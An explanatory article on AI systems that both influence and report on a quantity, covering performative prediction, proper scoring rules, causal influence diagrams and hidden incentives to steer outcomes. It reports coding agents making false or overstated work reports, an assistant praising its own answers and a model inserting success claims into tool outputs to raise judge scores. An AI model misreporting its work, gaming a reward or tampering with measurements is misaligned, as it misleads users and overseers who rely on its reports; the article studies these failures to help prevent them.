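# When an AI Reports on Something It Also Influences: Keeping the Reports Honest

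## What the conflict of roles is

Many AI systems report on things they also change. A navigation service predicts traffic, and drivers who see the prediction take other roads. A coding agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs commands for a user, changes a program and then tells the user whether it works. Such a system has two roles, changing a quantity and describing it. The roles conflict when the system can earn a better score by manipulating the quantity, altering the evidence about it, or describing it too favourably.

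Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a case from a real conversation. A user complained that a program failed because its database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and told the user that the tables would now exist before anything tried to query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent reread the routine and found that the routine discarded every piece of SQL (the language of database commands) because each piece began with a comment.

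The agent did make the edit, but its statement about the edit's effect was false. Nothing in the conversation shows that the agent lied, or that any score tempted it to. Its position matters here because it both did the work and reported on it, and the user had no other evidence until the restart.

### Four terms and three links

In another case from the same collection, an agent rebuilt a plugin that had been freezing its host program, OpenCode, at startup. The agent then ran a standalone test with a mock client in place of the real one, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. It told the user that the plugin should start normally. The user tried it, and OpenCode hung again.

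The *target quantity* is the thing in the world that the AI has to predict, observe or grade, which here is whether the plugin starts inside OpenCode. The *record* is the measurement or log that stands for the target quantity, here the test result. The *report* is what the AI says about the target quantity. In this example the record was genuine, but it covered less than the AI claimed. The *reward* is the number that a training procedure or an evaluation assigns to what the system did.

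A diagram of the conflict has five boxes. On the left is the system's output, meaning everything it does: edits, recommendations, published statements. In the middle are the target quantity and the record, with an arrow from the target quantity to the record, since a measurement ought to follow the thing it measures. The report sits below them and the reward is on the right, with an arrow running into it from the record. All of that is ordinary. Three more arrows make the trouble:

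- **Output to target quantity.** The system can change the thing it reports on.
- **Output to record.** The system can change the measurement and leave the thing itself as it was.
- **Report to reward.** The system's own statement counts towards its score.

A report is also an output, so it can itself change the target quantity, and a public forecast does exactly this.

An arrow out of the output box shows only that the system can influence something. An *incentive to influence* exists when changing the target quantity or its record would raise the reward. A navigation service that isn't rewarded for accurate travel times may still cause a traffic jam, but it has no incentive to cause one. A *separation* is a design choice that removes one of the links.

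Four kinds of system recur in the research on this problem: forecasts, recommenders, self-assessments and sensors. In forecasts and recommenders, the problem arises mostly because the output affects the target quantity. In self-assessments it arises mostly because the report affects the reward, and in sensors mostly because the output affects the record.

A forecast that changes the probability of the outcome it predicts is a *performative prediction*. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that if a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it. A forecast can also make its predicted outcome more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes bank customers who pay higher interest because a model rated them risky, and who default more often because of the higher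 interest. The link that matters most here is the one from the output, which is the forecast, to the target quantity.

A recommender learns what people like by showing them things and counting clicks. When it predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to click. The effect of the output on the target quantity matters most here too, because what people see for months may change what they want. Prominence also distorts the click record, since it raises clicks even if tastes don't change.

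Self-assessment is the conflict to worry about, because an agent's report directly affects its reward when it grades its own work or when a grader reads its closing summary. Yang and colleagues cite SALMON, a project for training assistants, in which the assistant began adding remarks that its answers were helpful or perfect. The developers responded by adding a principle against judging its own performance.

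A system judged by a sensor, such as a camera, a test suite or a log, may be able to alter it so that the record shows a good outcome that did not occur. This is *measurement tampering*, and it affects the link from output to record. Something close to it happened in Qwen-AgentWorld, which trained a model to predict what software tools would return. According to Yang and colleagues, the model learned to insert assurances of success into the tool results it predicted, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate.

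### Scoring a forecaster who cannot touch the event

Rewarding honest forecasts is an old problem with a good solution, provided that the forecaster has only one role. Suppose a forecaster states a probability *q* that it will rain tomorrow, and let *y* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the penalty (*q* − *y*)², which is small when a confident forecast is right and large when it is wrong.

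If the true chance of rain is *p*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term on the right contains the report, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so every other report has a higher expected penalty. If the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 0.85 raises that to 0.2325, reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30. The forecaster knows only its own belief about *p*, but the same algebra applies to that belief, so it expects the lowest penalty when it reports what it believes. A scoring rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

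The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted precisely this. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing scores tempted weather forecasters into "hedging", that is, into working out which forecast would score well instead of what the weather would do. (Brier's own formula adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its numbers are twice those above. In the paper's example it rained on three occasions out of ten, and a constant forecast of 0.3 scores 0.42, where the one-number form gives 0.21.)

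The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), measures how uncertain the event is. A forecaster who can influence the event can change this term, unlike one who only watches the weather. If the forecaster raises the chance from 0.7 to 0.9 and reports honestly in both cases, its expected penalty falls from 0.21 to 0.09. The rule still penalizes misreporting at any fixed *p*, but it also gives the forecaster an unintended incentive to make the event more predictable.

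In a 1956 paper on the value of information, the computer scientist John McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast "can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption without stating it.

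In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) considers someone who pays a weatherman for advice and needs a payment rule that makes the weatherman state his actual subjective probabilities. McCarthy then considers a contractor whose actions alone decide how a business turns out, and conjectures that the only way to motivate such a contractor fully is to sell him the business. In these examples one person reports and another acts, whereas the AI systems in the four cases above do both at once.

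Forecasts that move markets or traffic clearly violate the 1956 assumption, as do recommendations that change tastes. Self-assessment violates it too, though less obviously. Suppose a model answers a question, states its confidence that the answer is right, and is scored on that confidence with the Brier penalty. The event being forecast is whether the answer is correct, and the model chose the answer. It can therefore avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

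Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, address this worry by adding a point for a correct answer. A model that states its true chance of success *p* then has an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which is *p*², so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. This fix depends on how the added reward is designed. If the reward for correctness itself varies with stated confidence, models can find ways to game it, as *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) demonstrates on practical datasets.

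A similar assumption fails with sensors if the system can alter the record that someone later uses to decide whether an event happened. Even if the system has no influence on the event itself, its score works out the same as if it did.

Social scientists described this problem in human forecasts long before anyone trained a model. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described, and concluded that such forecasting could not work. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the phenomenon its usual name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which tells a parable of a sound bank that fails in 1932 because its depositors hear that it is failing and queue up to withdraw their money. Merton contrasts this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not influence its orbit. A footnote covers the opposite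 case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that prevents it from coming true.

In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) answered Morgenstern's pessimism. They distinguished private predictions, which affect nothing, from public ones, and showed that under fairly mild conditions some public prediction will still be correct after people have reacted to it (a *fixed point*). However, a forecaster's pay won't necessarily lead it to make that prediction.

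### How reward shapes behaviour

Developers train many current AI systems by *reinforcement learning*. The model produces an output for a task, a reward function scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. Over many rounds the model comes to produce whatever scores well on average, without needing to plan or want anything. The designer's intentions affect this process only through the reward function. If the function gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, a wrong guess scores no worse than no answer, and, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes, models then have an incentive to guess when they are uncertain. Similarly, if it gives higher scores to reports that sound finished, training makes such reports more likely.

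When a system influences what it predicts, the reward can therefore reinforce the influence as well as the prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a newly deployed model into the error it would have made on the data as they stood before its deployment and the change in error caused by its effect on the data. Reducing the first is *learning*, and reducing the second is *steering*. A music service can cut its errors by learning what listeners like, or by narrowing their tastes until they are easy to predict.

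Two systems with the same influence on the world can have quite different incentives to steer it, depending on how the developer trains them. Suppose the developer periodically retrains a predictor on whatever data the last version produced. Each round fits the new model to data that are already fixed, so the training doesn't reward steering, even though the deployed model still influences people. Reinforcement learning on what happens after deployment does reward steering, because an output that makes users more predictable gets more reward.

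### Honesty, accuracy and good outcomes

A report is *honest* if it matches what the AI believes and *accurate* if it matches the facts. Whether things turn out well is a separate matter again. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test around the difference between honesty and accuracy because developers kept presenting factual quizzes as tests of honesty, when a model can do better on a quiz just by knowing more. (They apply "accuracy" to the model's belief. Here it applies to the report, since that is what the user receives.)

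An agent can be dishonest even when its work is good and its report is true. Suppose an agent's checks lead it to believe that its repair is broken, but it announces that the repair works. The checks were faulty, and the repair is fine. The user has a working program, but the report was true only by luck, so the user should not count on the next one.

A report can also be inaccurate when the work is sound and the reporter is honest. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. The files existed and the work was sound. The agent probably miscounted, in which case its report was honest.

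Accuracy checks will miss a failure that affects only outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment. But radiotherapy would have helped them, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it. They now die sooner, and the model distinguishes short survivors from long ones even better than before, so the deployment would look like a success to anyone who monitored only the predictions.

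When a system influences what it reports on, an honest report should match what the system believes *given that the report has been made*. Suppose a forecaster believes that a bank is sound, but also that the bank will collapse if the forecaster predicts a collapse. Predicting a collapse can then be honest, and even accurate, even though it ruins the bank. Honesty alone is therefore not enough to keep a forecaster harmless.

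Judging whether a report is honest also requires knowing what the AI believes. As a working definition, Ren and colleagues treat a model's belief as the answer it consistently gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. This works for facts such as a poverty rate, which the model can state in a neutral setting, but it is harder to apply to an agent's opinion of a program it just wrote. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concedes that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

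Researchers who study coding agents often avoid the difficulty by comparing the agent's report with its log. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) count an *overclaim* when an agent claims in its final report to have done work that its transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This comparison shows whether the report describes the work accurately, but not whether the agent knew better.

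## Finding the conflict and measuring the influence

Comparing an agent's report with its log catches a false report after the fact. Anyone who builds or approves a system needs to know earlier whether it could gain by influencing what it reports on. This takes three steps: listing every path from the system's outputs to the target quantity, the record and the reward; checking whether the reward favours influence along each path; and measuring how strong each path is.

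### Listing the paths

In the lending example, the model makes applicants more likely to default, or fail to repay, by raising the interest rate. The risk score is the model's estimate of the chance of default, and the developer rewards the model for accuracy. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that the model can also influence applicants less directly, because those who know that a model is judging them may change their payment patterns, which breaks the correlations it learned.

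The model's outputs also affect which outcomes enter the data. If the score leads the lender to refuse a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

Paths of influence are easy to miss. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, reproduces a classification of feedback loops that works well as a checklist. It covers decisions that change who appears in the data, people's own characteristics, the values of the model's inputs, the outcomes themselves, and which outcomes get recorded. It also covers people who deliberately adapt to the model. For instance, a patient who knows that "high-risk" patients get extra follow-up care might exaggerate symptoms at discharge.

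### Which paths lead to reward

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of causes and effects with three kinds of node: the system's decision, the reward (usually called utility), and everything else that matters. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision means that the system has that information when it decides. For the lender, leaving refusals aside, the arrows are:

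- payment history → risk score, and payment history → default
- risk score → interest rate → default
- risk score → accuracy reward, and default → accuracy reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for reading such a diagram. A variable is at risk when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. They call this an *instrumental control incentive*, because controlling the variable is a means of getting reward. They prove that if no such path exists, no system with that diagram has the incentive, and that if one exists, at least one system with that diagram does.

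In the lender's diagram, the interest rate and the default both lie on such a path. Payment history does not, because this applicant's score comes too late to change it, although a model that could rewrite payment histories could use that to increase its reward. A letter telling the applicant the score would also fail the test, because the score would affect the letter but the letter, though it might upset the applicant, would not affect the reward.

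To illustrate the definition, suppose the lender charges a high rate for scores of 0.5 or more and a low rate otherwise, and that one borrower would default with probability 0.45 at the low rate and 0.70 at the high rate. Under the Brier penalty, a score of 0.45 leads to the low rate and an expected penalty of 0.2475. A score of 0.70 leads to the high rate and an expected penalty of 0.21. Both scores are accurate once the lender has acted on them, but the one that makes the borrower more likely to default has the lower expected penalty.

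Everitt and colleagues define the incentive with a thought experiment that keeps the best decision, here a score of 0.70, but sets the interest rate to what another score would have produced. At the low rate, the borrower defaults with probability 0.45, and the expected penalty for a score of 0.70 rises to 0.31. The reward therefore depends on how the score affects the interest rate, so the incentive exists under their definition.

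The same diagram fits a borrower whose chance of default is 0.10 at the low rate and 0.20 at the high rate. For this borrower, the best score is 0.10, with an expected penalty of 0.09, and the model would incur a larger penalty by pushing the borrower into the high rate. The diagram doesn't distinguish this borrower from the earlier one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't compare the strength of incentives, requires knowing the causal links, and works poorly when those links change over time. Still, designers often know the links that matter most, because they built them.

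A diagram can also suggest a repair. In the paper's main example, a recommender earns reward for clicks and so has an incentive to change users' opinions, perhaps with emotional posts that make clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. The lender could similarly score its model against a separate estimate of whether the borrower would repay at a standard rate. This works only if that estimate excludes the effect of the rates that earlier scores produced. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention another repair, predicting default for a given interest rate, but this wouldn't stop applicants from changing their payment patterns.

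Later researchers have used the test for systems that act many times. *MONA* (2025) applies it to each action of an agent trained by reinforcement learning. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. The paper proposes a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. This removes the control incentive over anything after the current step. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same diagrams to study how to get a model to report what it knows.

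### Steering that nobody trained for

A diagram can show that steering would raise the reward. Reinforcement learning then pushes the model toward steering, but periodic retraining does not, because it computes its updates differently.

Suppose the developer trains the lender's model by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly nudges the model in the direction that reduces its error. For a score *q* and an observed outcome *y*, the Brier penalty (*q* − *y*)² has slope 2(*q* − *y*). This slope treats *y* as a fixed number. If *f*(*q*) is the chance of default once the lender has acted on the score (here a smooth function of *q*), the slope is on average 2(*q* − *f*(*q*)), and the nudges stop when the score equals the chance of default that it produces. The full expected penalty is

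(*q* − *f*(*q*))² + *f*(*q*)(1 − *f*(*q*)),

and where *q* = *f*(*q*) its slope is *f*′(*q*)(1 − 2*f*(*q*)), which is usually not zero. The model could therefore still gain by moving the outcome, but gradient descent on observed outcomes never computes that gain.

Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, make this argument for proper scoring rules in general. They also point out that policy-gradient methods, which try out forecasts and reinforce those that score well, can pick up the missing term. So can Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each possible forecast's score.

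It would be a mistake to conclude that a developer who sticks to gradient descent is safe. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four routes by which steering could arise even if nobody trains a model on the effects of its forecasts. One is search. A model may compare candidate forecasts and issue the one with the best expected score, either because a developer built it that way or because it learned to. For the first borrower above, such a model would choose 0.70. Another route is selection between models, by a training procedure or by economic competition. Generalisation is a third: a model trained entirely on historical data, which it could not influence, may behave differently in deployment if it knows that it can now influence the outcome. Lastly, developers may come to build powerful models by methods other than gradient descent, and then the argument about slopes no longer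 applies. (Hudson's own remedy is to make forecasters compete for scores that add up to zero.)

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had already tested the selection route in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, which studies systems that change the distribution of their own future data. They call an incentive *hidden* if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and built two very simple tests to see which training methods keep it hidden.

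In their supervised-learning test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each in the current round is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round, which makes it trivial to predict. A learner that does this accepts a larger error in the current round to make the next one easier.

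The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the agent to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation would show that the training was somehow rewarding effects on the future.

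With ordinary gradient training, learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Many learners now failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement, even though the reward was the same.

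Part of the explanation is that selection works over a longer period than the training inside it. But this cannot explain why learners failed even when replacement happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also relies on a correlation, since an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too and so has a better score. They checked this using Q-learning with no selection and no weight on future reward. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time. Giving future reward no weight therefore does not guarantee that a system will ignore the future.

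To fix this, they tried *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices accuracy to make the next round easier, another learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the sacrifice. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, but with ten learners and replacement at every step, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

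It did not work in their simulated news recommender, where showing a story increased interest in its topic and users who disliked what they saw tended to leave. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also shifted users' interests and the mix of users faster. It caused less shift than ordinary training among recommenders with low accuracy, and more shift only above 60 percent accuracy. A weak prototype may therefore pass a test that a stronger version would fail.

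Later authors have mostly extended the argument about selection without repeating the experiments. Treutlein and Hudson note that a search over training settings has the same effect if it judges each setting by the total error over a whole run. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft and the developer keeps the one that did best in the final game. Its author is unsure how far such cases apply to real training and would want to work through the details of a procedure before ruling out the incentive. That caution seems right, because the 2020 tests show what selection can do in tiny environments designed to expose it, and they are little evidence of how often it happens in practice. But the risky step is an ordinary one, and a lender that runs ten versions of its model in ten regions for a year and keeps the most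 accurate may be selecting the version that did most to make its borrowers predictable.

### Measuring the influence

The most direct way to measure a forecast's influence is to withhold it at random. Suppose a company predicts which customers will cancel their subscriptions. It shows the forecast to its sales staff for 1,000 randomly chosen customers and hides it for another 1,000. If 12% of the first group cancel and 9% of the second, showing the forecast raised cancellations by an estimated 3 percentage points, perhaps because staff stopped trying to keep customers who were forecast to leave.

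The standard error of the difference is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 1,000 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0137,

or 1.37 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 5.7 points. The company can be fairly confident that the forecast has some effect, but not whether the effect is trivial or more than half of the original cancellation rate. To narrow the interval to one point either side, it would need about 7,200 customers in each group.

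An average can also hide a strong influence. If the forecast raised cancellations by four points among customers with high scores and lowered them by four among an equal number with low scores, the overall difference would be zero, even though the forecast was self-fulfilling in both groups. The company should therefore also compute and store the forecast for the hidden cases, and compare shown and hidden cases with similar scores. Platforms can run a similar experiment on feeds by changing the ranking for randomly chosen users.

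Withholding a forecast in some cases shows what happens with and without it. A new model would give the same people different scores, so predicting its effect requires varying the forecast itself, for example by adding random noise. Both designs can be unacceptable. Fybish and Susnjak point to the ethical problem of denying some patients a medical model's help, and lending regulations rule out random interest rates.

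*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that a lender cannot, in general, learn the same thing from its existing logs. If the model always gives the same score to applicants with the same features, the log never contains two such applicants with different scores, so the lender cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of the features.

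They identify three conditions under which logs are enough:

- **The predictions contained some randomness.** The logs then show similar people with different scores. They support conclusions about a new model only if its scores were also possible for those people under the old one.
- **The model was more complex than the direct effect of the features.** Suppose the outcome depends on a feature *x* and the score *s* as *ax* + *bs*. If the score was a multiple of *x*, many pairs of *a* and *b* fit the log equally well. If the score also contained an *x*² term, any curvature in the outcome must have come through the score, and its size gives *b*.
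- **The predictions came in a few distinct grades.** Applicants just above and just below a cut-off are nearly identical but get different grades, so a jump in defaults at the cut-off reveals the effect of the grade.

The last two conditions also require the effects of the features and the score to add up without interacting. An analyst may be wrong about that, or about the curvature, and the error may not show up in the log. Random variation is safer because it needs neither assumption.

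Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on census income data with simulated effects. When any of the three held, a model that took the old predictions as an extra input forecast the results of a new predictor about as well as a model trained on that predictor's own data. When none held, adding the old predictions made the forecasts worse. Even a little noise was enough to make the method work.

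This analysis requires the lender to have stored its predictions, which public datasets rarely include. It also assumes that one person's score doesn't affect another's outcome and that the model doesn't change who applies or what features they have. Traffic forecasts violate the first assumption, and applicants who adapt their payment patterns violate the second.

An estimate of the influence's strength also indicates how wrong a developer will be about a new model when relying on old data. In the simplest case Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider, the outcome rises by *α* for each unit of the prediction. A predictor fitted under the old model then has an extra squared error of *α*² times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. If *α* = 0.5 and the predictions differ by 0.2 for everyone, the extra error is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. Doubling either *α* or the difference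 in predictions makes the extra error four times as large.

### Strength against impact

A strong influence may matter very little, as when a video game's characters adapt to the player. Fybish and Susnjak therefore rate systems on two scales. *Strength* is how far deploying the model changes the data on which its developer later trains or evaluates it. *Impact* is how serious the consequences of that change are. Their examples are:

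| | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low strength** | Earthquake aftershock forecasts | Retail stock forecasts | A trading model that exploits a market once |
| **Medium strength** | Personal music recommendations | Online shop recommendations | Risk scores for bail decisions |
| **High strength** | Behaviour of video game characters | Surge pricing for taxis | Credit scoring |

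They recommend ordinary monitoring for systems with low strength and low or medium impact, and consider automatic retraining acceptable for those with medium or high strength and low impact. They recommend human governance and possibly a redesign for every high-impact system, whatever its strength. For credit scoring, they suggest designing the model around borrowers' financial health. Online shops and surge pricing fall into none of these zones, although the table of examples suggests an algorithm for each.

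Fybish and Susnjak acknowledge that placing a system in the matrix is subjective and that practitioners still lack tools for doing it. The matrix has no threshold for deciding whether the three-point rise in cancellations is low or medium strength. The definition of impact is also hard to apply consistently. It should count only harm that the model's influence causes, so a hurricane forecast has almost no impact in this sense, however many lives it saves. But the rating for retail stock forecasts is based on the cost of wrong predictions, which a shop would bear even if its forecasts influenced nothing.

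Neither scale accounts for what a model was rewarded for in training. Two pricing models that move demand equally would fall in the same cell and get the same recommendation, even if only one of them was rewarded for steering demand.

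## Scoring a forecast that changes what it predicts

Randomly withholding a forecast can show that the forecast affects the outcome, but not what the forecaster should report, because the chance of the event depends on the report.

Suppose a public service forecasts whether a city's petrol stations will run dry this week. Drivers who read that a shortage is likely fill their tanks early, which makes a shortage more likely. Let *p* be the published probability and *f*(*p*) the true chance of a shortage once drivers have reacted to it. The function *f* is the *response function*. For the petrol forecast, take

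*f*(*p*) = 0.49 + 0.3*p*.

A forecast of zero leaves a 49% chance of a shortage, and each ten percentage points added to the forecast raise that chance by three points. An honest forecast has to match what the forecaster believes once it is out, so it has to satisfy *f*(*p*) = *p*, where *f*(*p*) is the chance of a shortage after a forecast of *p*. A forecast of 60% is too low because it leads to a 67% chance, while 80% is too high because it leads to 73%. The only forecast that satisfies the equation is 70%.

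### None, one or several fixed points

Such a self-consistent forecast is a fixed point of *f*. If *f* has no jumps, it has at least one fixed point. The graph of *f* starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 1, so it must meet the diagonal where the report equals the chance. If the slope of *f* also stays between −1 and 1, there is exactly one fixed point, as in the petrol example.

A warning that prevents what it warns of may have no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised Covid example, in which policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast of 0.9 triggers distancing, and infections stay low. A forecast of 0.2 triggers nothing, and infections soar. Every possible forecast is wrong. Real policymakers are less mechanical, and if their chance of acting rose smoothly with the forecast,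 a fixed point would reappear. But it would probably lie close to one half, which tells the public very little. (The forecaster could instead state the chance of many infections with distancing and without it, which is the subject of the next section.)

There may also be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the response function is

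*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. If the forecast is 0.1, the readers stay calm and the bank probably survives. If it is 0.9, they probably empty the bank. Both forecasts are honest and accurate.

The expected Brier penalty of an honest report is 0.09 at 0.1, 0.24 at 0.6 and 0.09 at 0.9. Honest reports of a likely calm week and a likely run therefore score equally well, and the uncertain one in the middle scores worse. Other proper scoring rules may break the tie, but Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule (one under which only an honest report gets the best expected score when the forecast has no influence) can make the middle report the best of the three.

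### Why 0.85 scores better than 0.70

The petrol forecast has a single honest report, and a forecaster paid by the Brier score still won't choose it. Its expected penalty is

*f*(*p*)(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *f*(*p*))*p*² = 0.49 − 0.68*p* + 0.4*p*².

The slope of this expression is −0.68 + 0.8*p*, which is zero at *p* = 0.85. Splitting the penalty into the squared gap between report and chance and the uncertainty of the event, *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)), shows where the advantage comes from:

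| Report | Resulting chance | Squared gap | Uncertainty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.640 | 0.020 | 0.230 | 0.250 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 1.00 | 0.790 | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

Reporting 0.85 adds 0.011 to the forecaster's penalty because the report is inaccurate, but it also lowers the penalty by 0.020 because it makes the week easier to predict. As a result, the city has shortages in 74.5% of weeks instead of 70%, or about one extra shortage every 22 weeks. Even a forecaster who announces a certain shortage scores no worse than an honest one.

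A small exaggeration always improves the forecaster's expected score here. If the forecaster reports 0.70 + *d*, the gap is 0.7*d*, so the penalty for being wrong is 0.49*d*², while the uncertainty falls by roughly 0.12*d*. When *d* is small, the drop in uncertainty is larger than the penalty. The forecaster exaggerates toward the closer extreme. With a fixed point of 0.30 and the same slope, the forecaster would report 0.15 and make shortages rarer. Drivers would benefit, but the report would still be wrong.

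In the bank example, the same arithmetic breaks the tie between 0.1 and 0.9 in favor of the worse outcome. If the AI declares a run certain, the chance of one rises to 0.946 and the expected penalty falls to 0.054, which is lower than for any other report.

### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem is not limited to contrived examples and that a better scoring rule would not remove it. For any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function that has that probability as its only fixed point, but for which some other report scores better. They also show that if a response function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth ones, then with probability one, no report short of complete certainty is both honest and optimal.

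An honest report can be optimal only if slightly exaggerating it to influence the event gains nothing. This requires either that the forecast have no influence at that point or that the scoring rule be flat there. The Brier score is flat at 0.5, where the event is equally hard to predict on either side. A random response function will almost never have its fixed point exactly at 0.5.

How far off the best report is depends on three quantities. Let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the chance is *p*, counting a higher score as better. For an event with two outcomes and a best report strictly between 0 and 1,

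*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × *G*′(*p*) / *G*″(*p*).

The first factor, *f*′(*p*), measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. *G*′(*p*) is how much the forecaster gains by making the event slightly more likely, and *G*″(*p*) is how sharply the scoring rule punishes misreporting. For more than two outcomes, the paper proves that a similar formula gives an upper limit on the error.

Under the Brier score, the right-hand side is *f*′(*p*) × (*p* − ½). In the petrol example that is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, the gap between 0.85 and 0.745. Since no probability is more than ½ away from ½, a forecaster can never gain by being more than 15 points off when the slope is 0.3.

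The logarithmic rule scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Its worst-case error is about 0.22 times the slope, compared with 0.5 times for the Brier score. A petrol forecaster scored this way would report about 0.79, and the chance of a shortage would be about 0.73.

For two outcomes, a designer can make the error as small as desired by using a rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the probability, *G*(*p*) = *e*^(*Kp*), so that *G*′/*G*″ is 1/*K*. To limit the petrol forecaster's error to one percentage point, *K* must be 0.3/0.01 = 30. The best report is then 0.714, and the true chance is 0.704.

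But this rule penalizes the same misreport about 150 times (*e*⁵) as heavily near two thirds as near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially, and they call it impractical. An AI trained on it might learn to predict well near two thirds and poorly near one half. Nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars in one range and a few cents in another. The designer also has to know in advance how strong the influence can be.

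With three or more outcomes, for any given strength of influence, there is an amount of error that no proper scoring rule can rule out, even an impractical one. A forecaster of two outcomes can only raise or lower one number, but a forecaster of three can also shift probability between outcomes in a direction that barely affects its score, and the world may respond in a way that raises that score. The error in the proof is small, about 0.013 times the strength of the influence when that influence is weak, so a good approximation to a perfect rule may still exist.

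The paper also simulates forecasts with five possible outcomes under the Brier score, using 1,000 random linear response functions, and 948 of the runs finished. The distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.100, about the same as moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another, and the median was 0.076. The error was more closely related to how lopsided the honest forecast was than to how strong the influence was. Nobody knows how closely real response functions resemble random linear ones, so these figures suggest that noticeable errors are normal but don't show how large they are in any real market or city.

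Small errors aren't always reassuring, either. In the two-outcome simulations, the error shrank again once the influence became very strong. Suppose drivers react so strongly that *f*(*p*) = 0.07 + 0.9*p*. The fixed point is still 0.70, but the best report is now 1, which produces a chance of 0.97. Checking only accuracy would reveal an error of three points but miss that the forecaster had raised the chance of a shortage from 70% to 97%.

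### Learners that ignore their own influence

All these errors come from a forecaster that accounts for its own influence. Periodic retraining, as with the lender's model, does not account for that influence.

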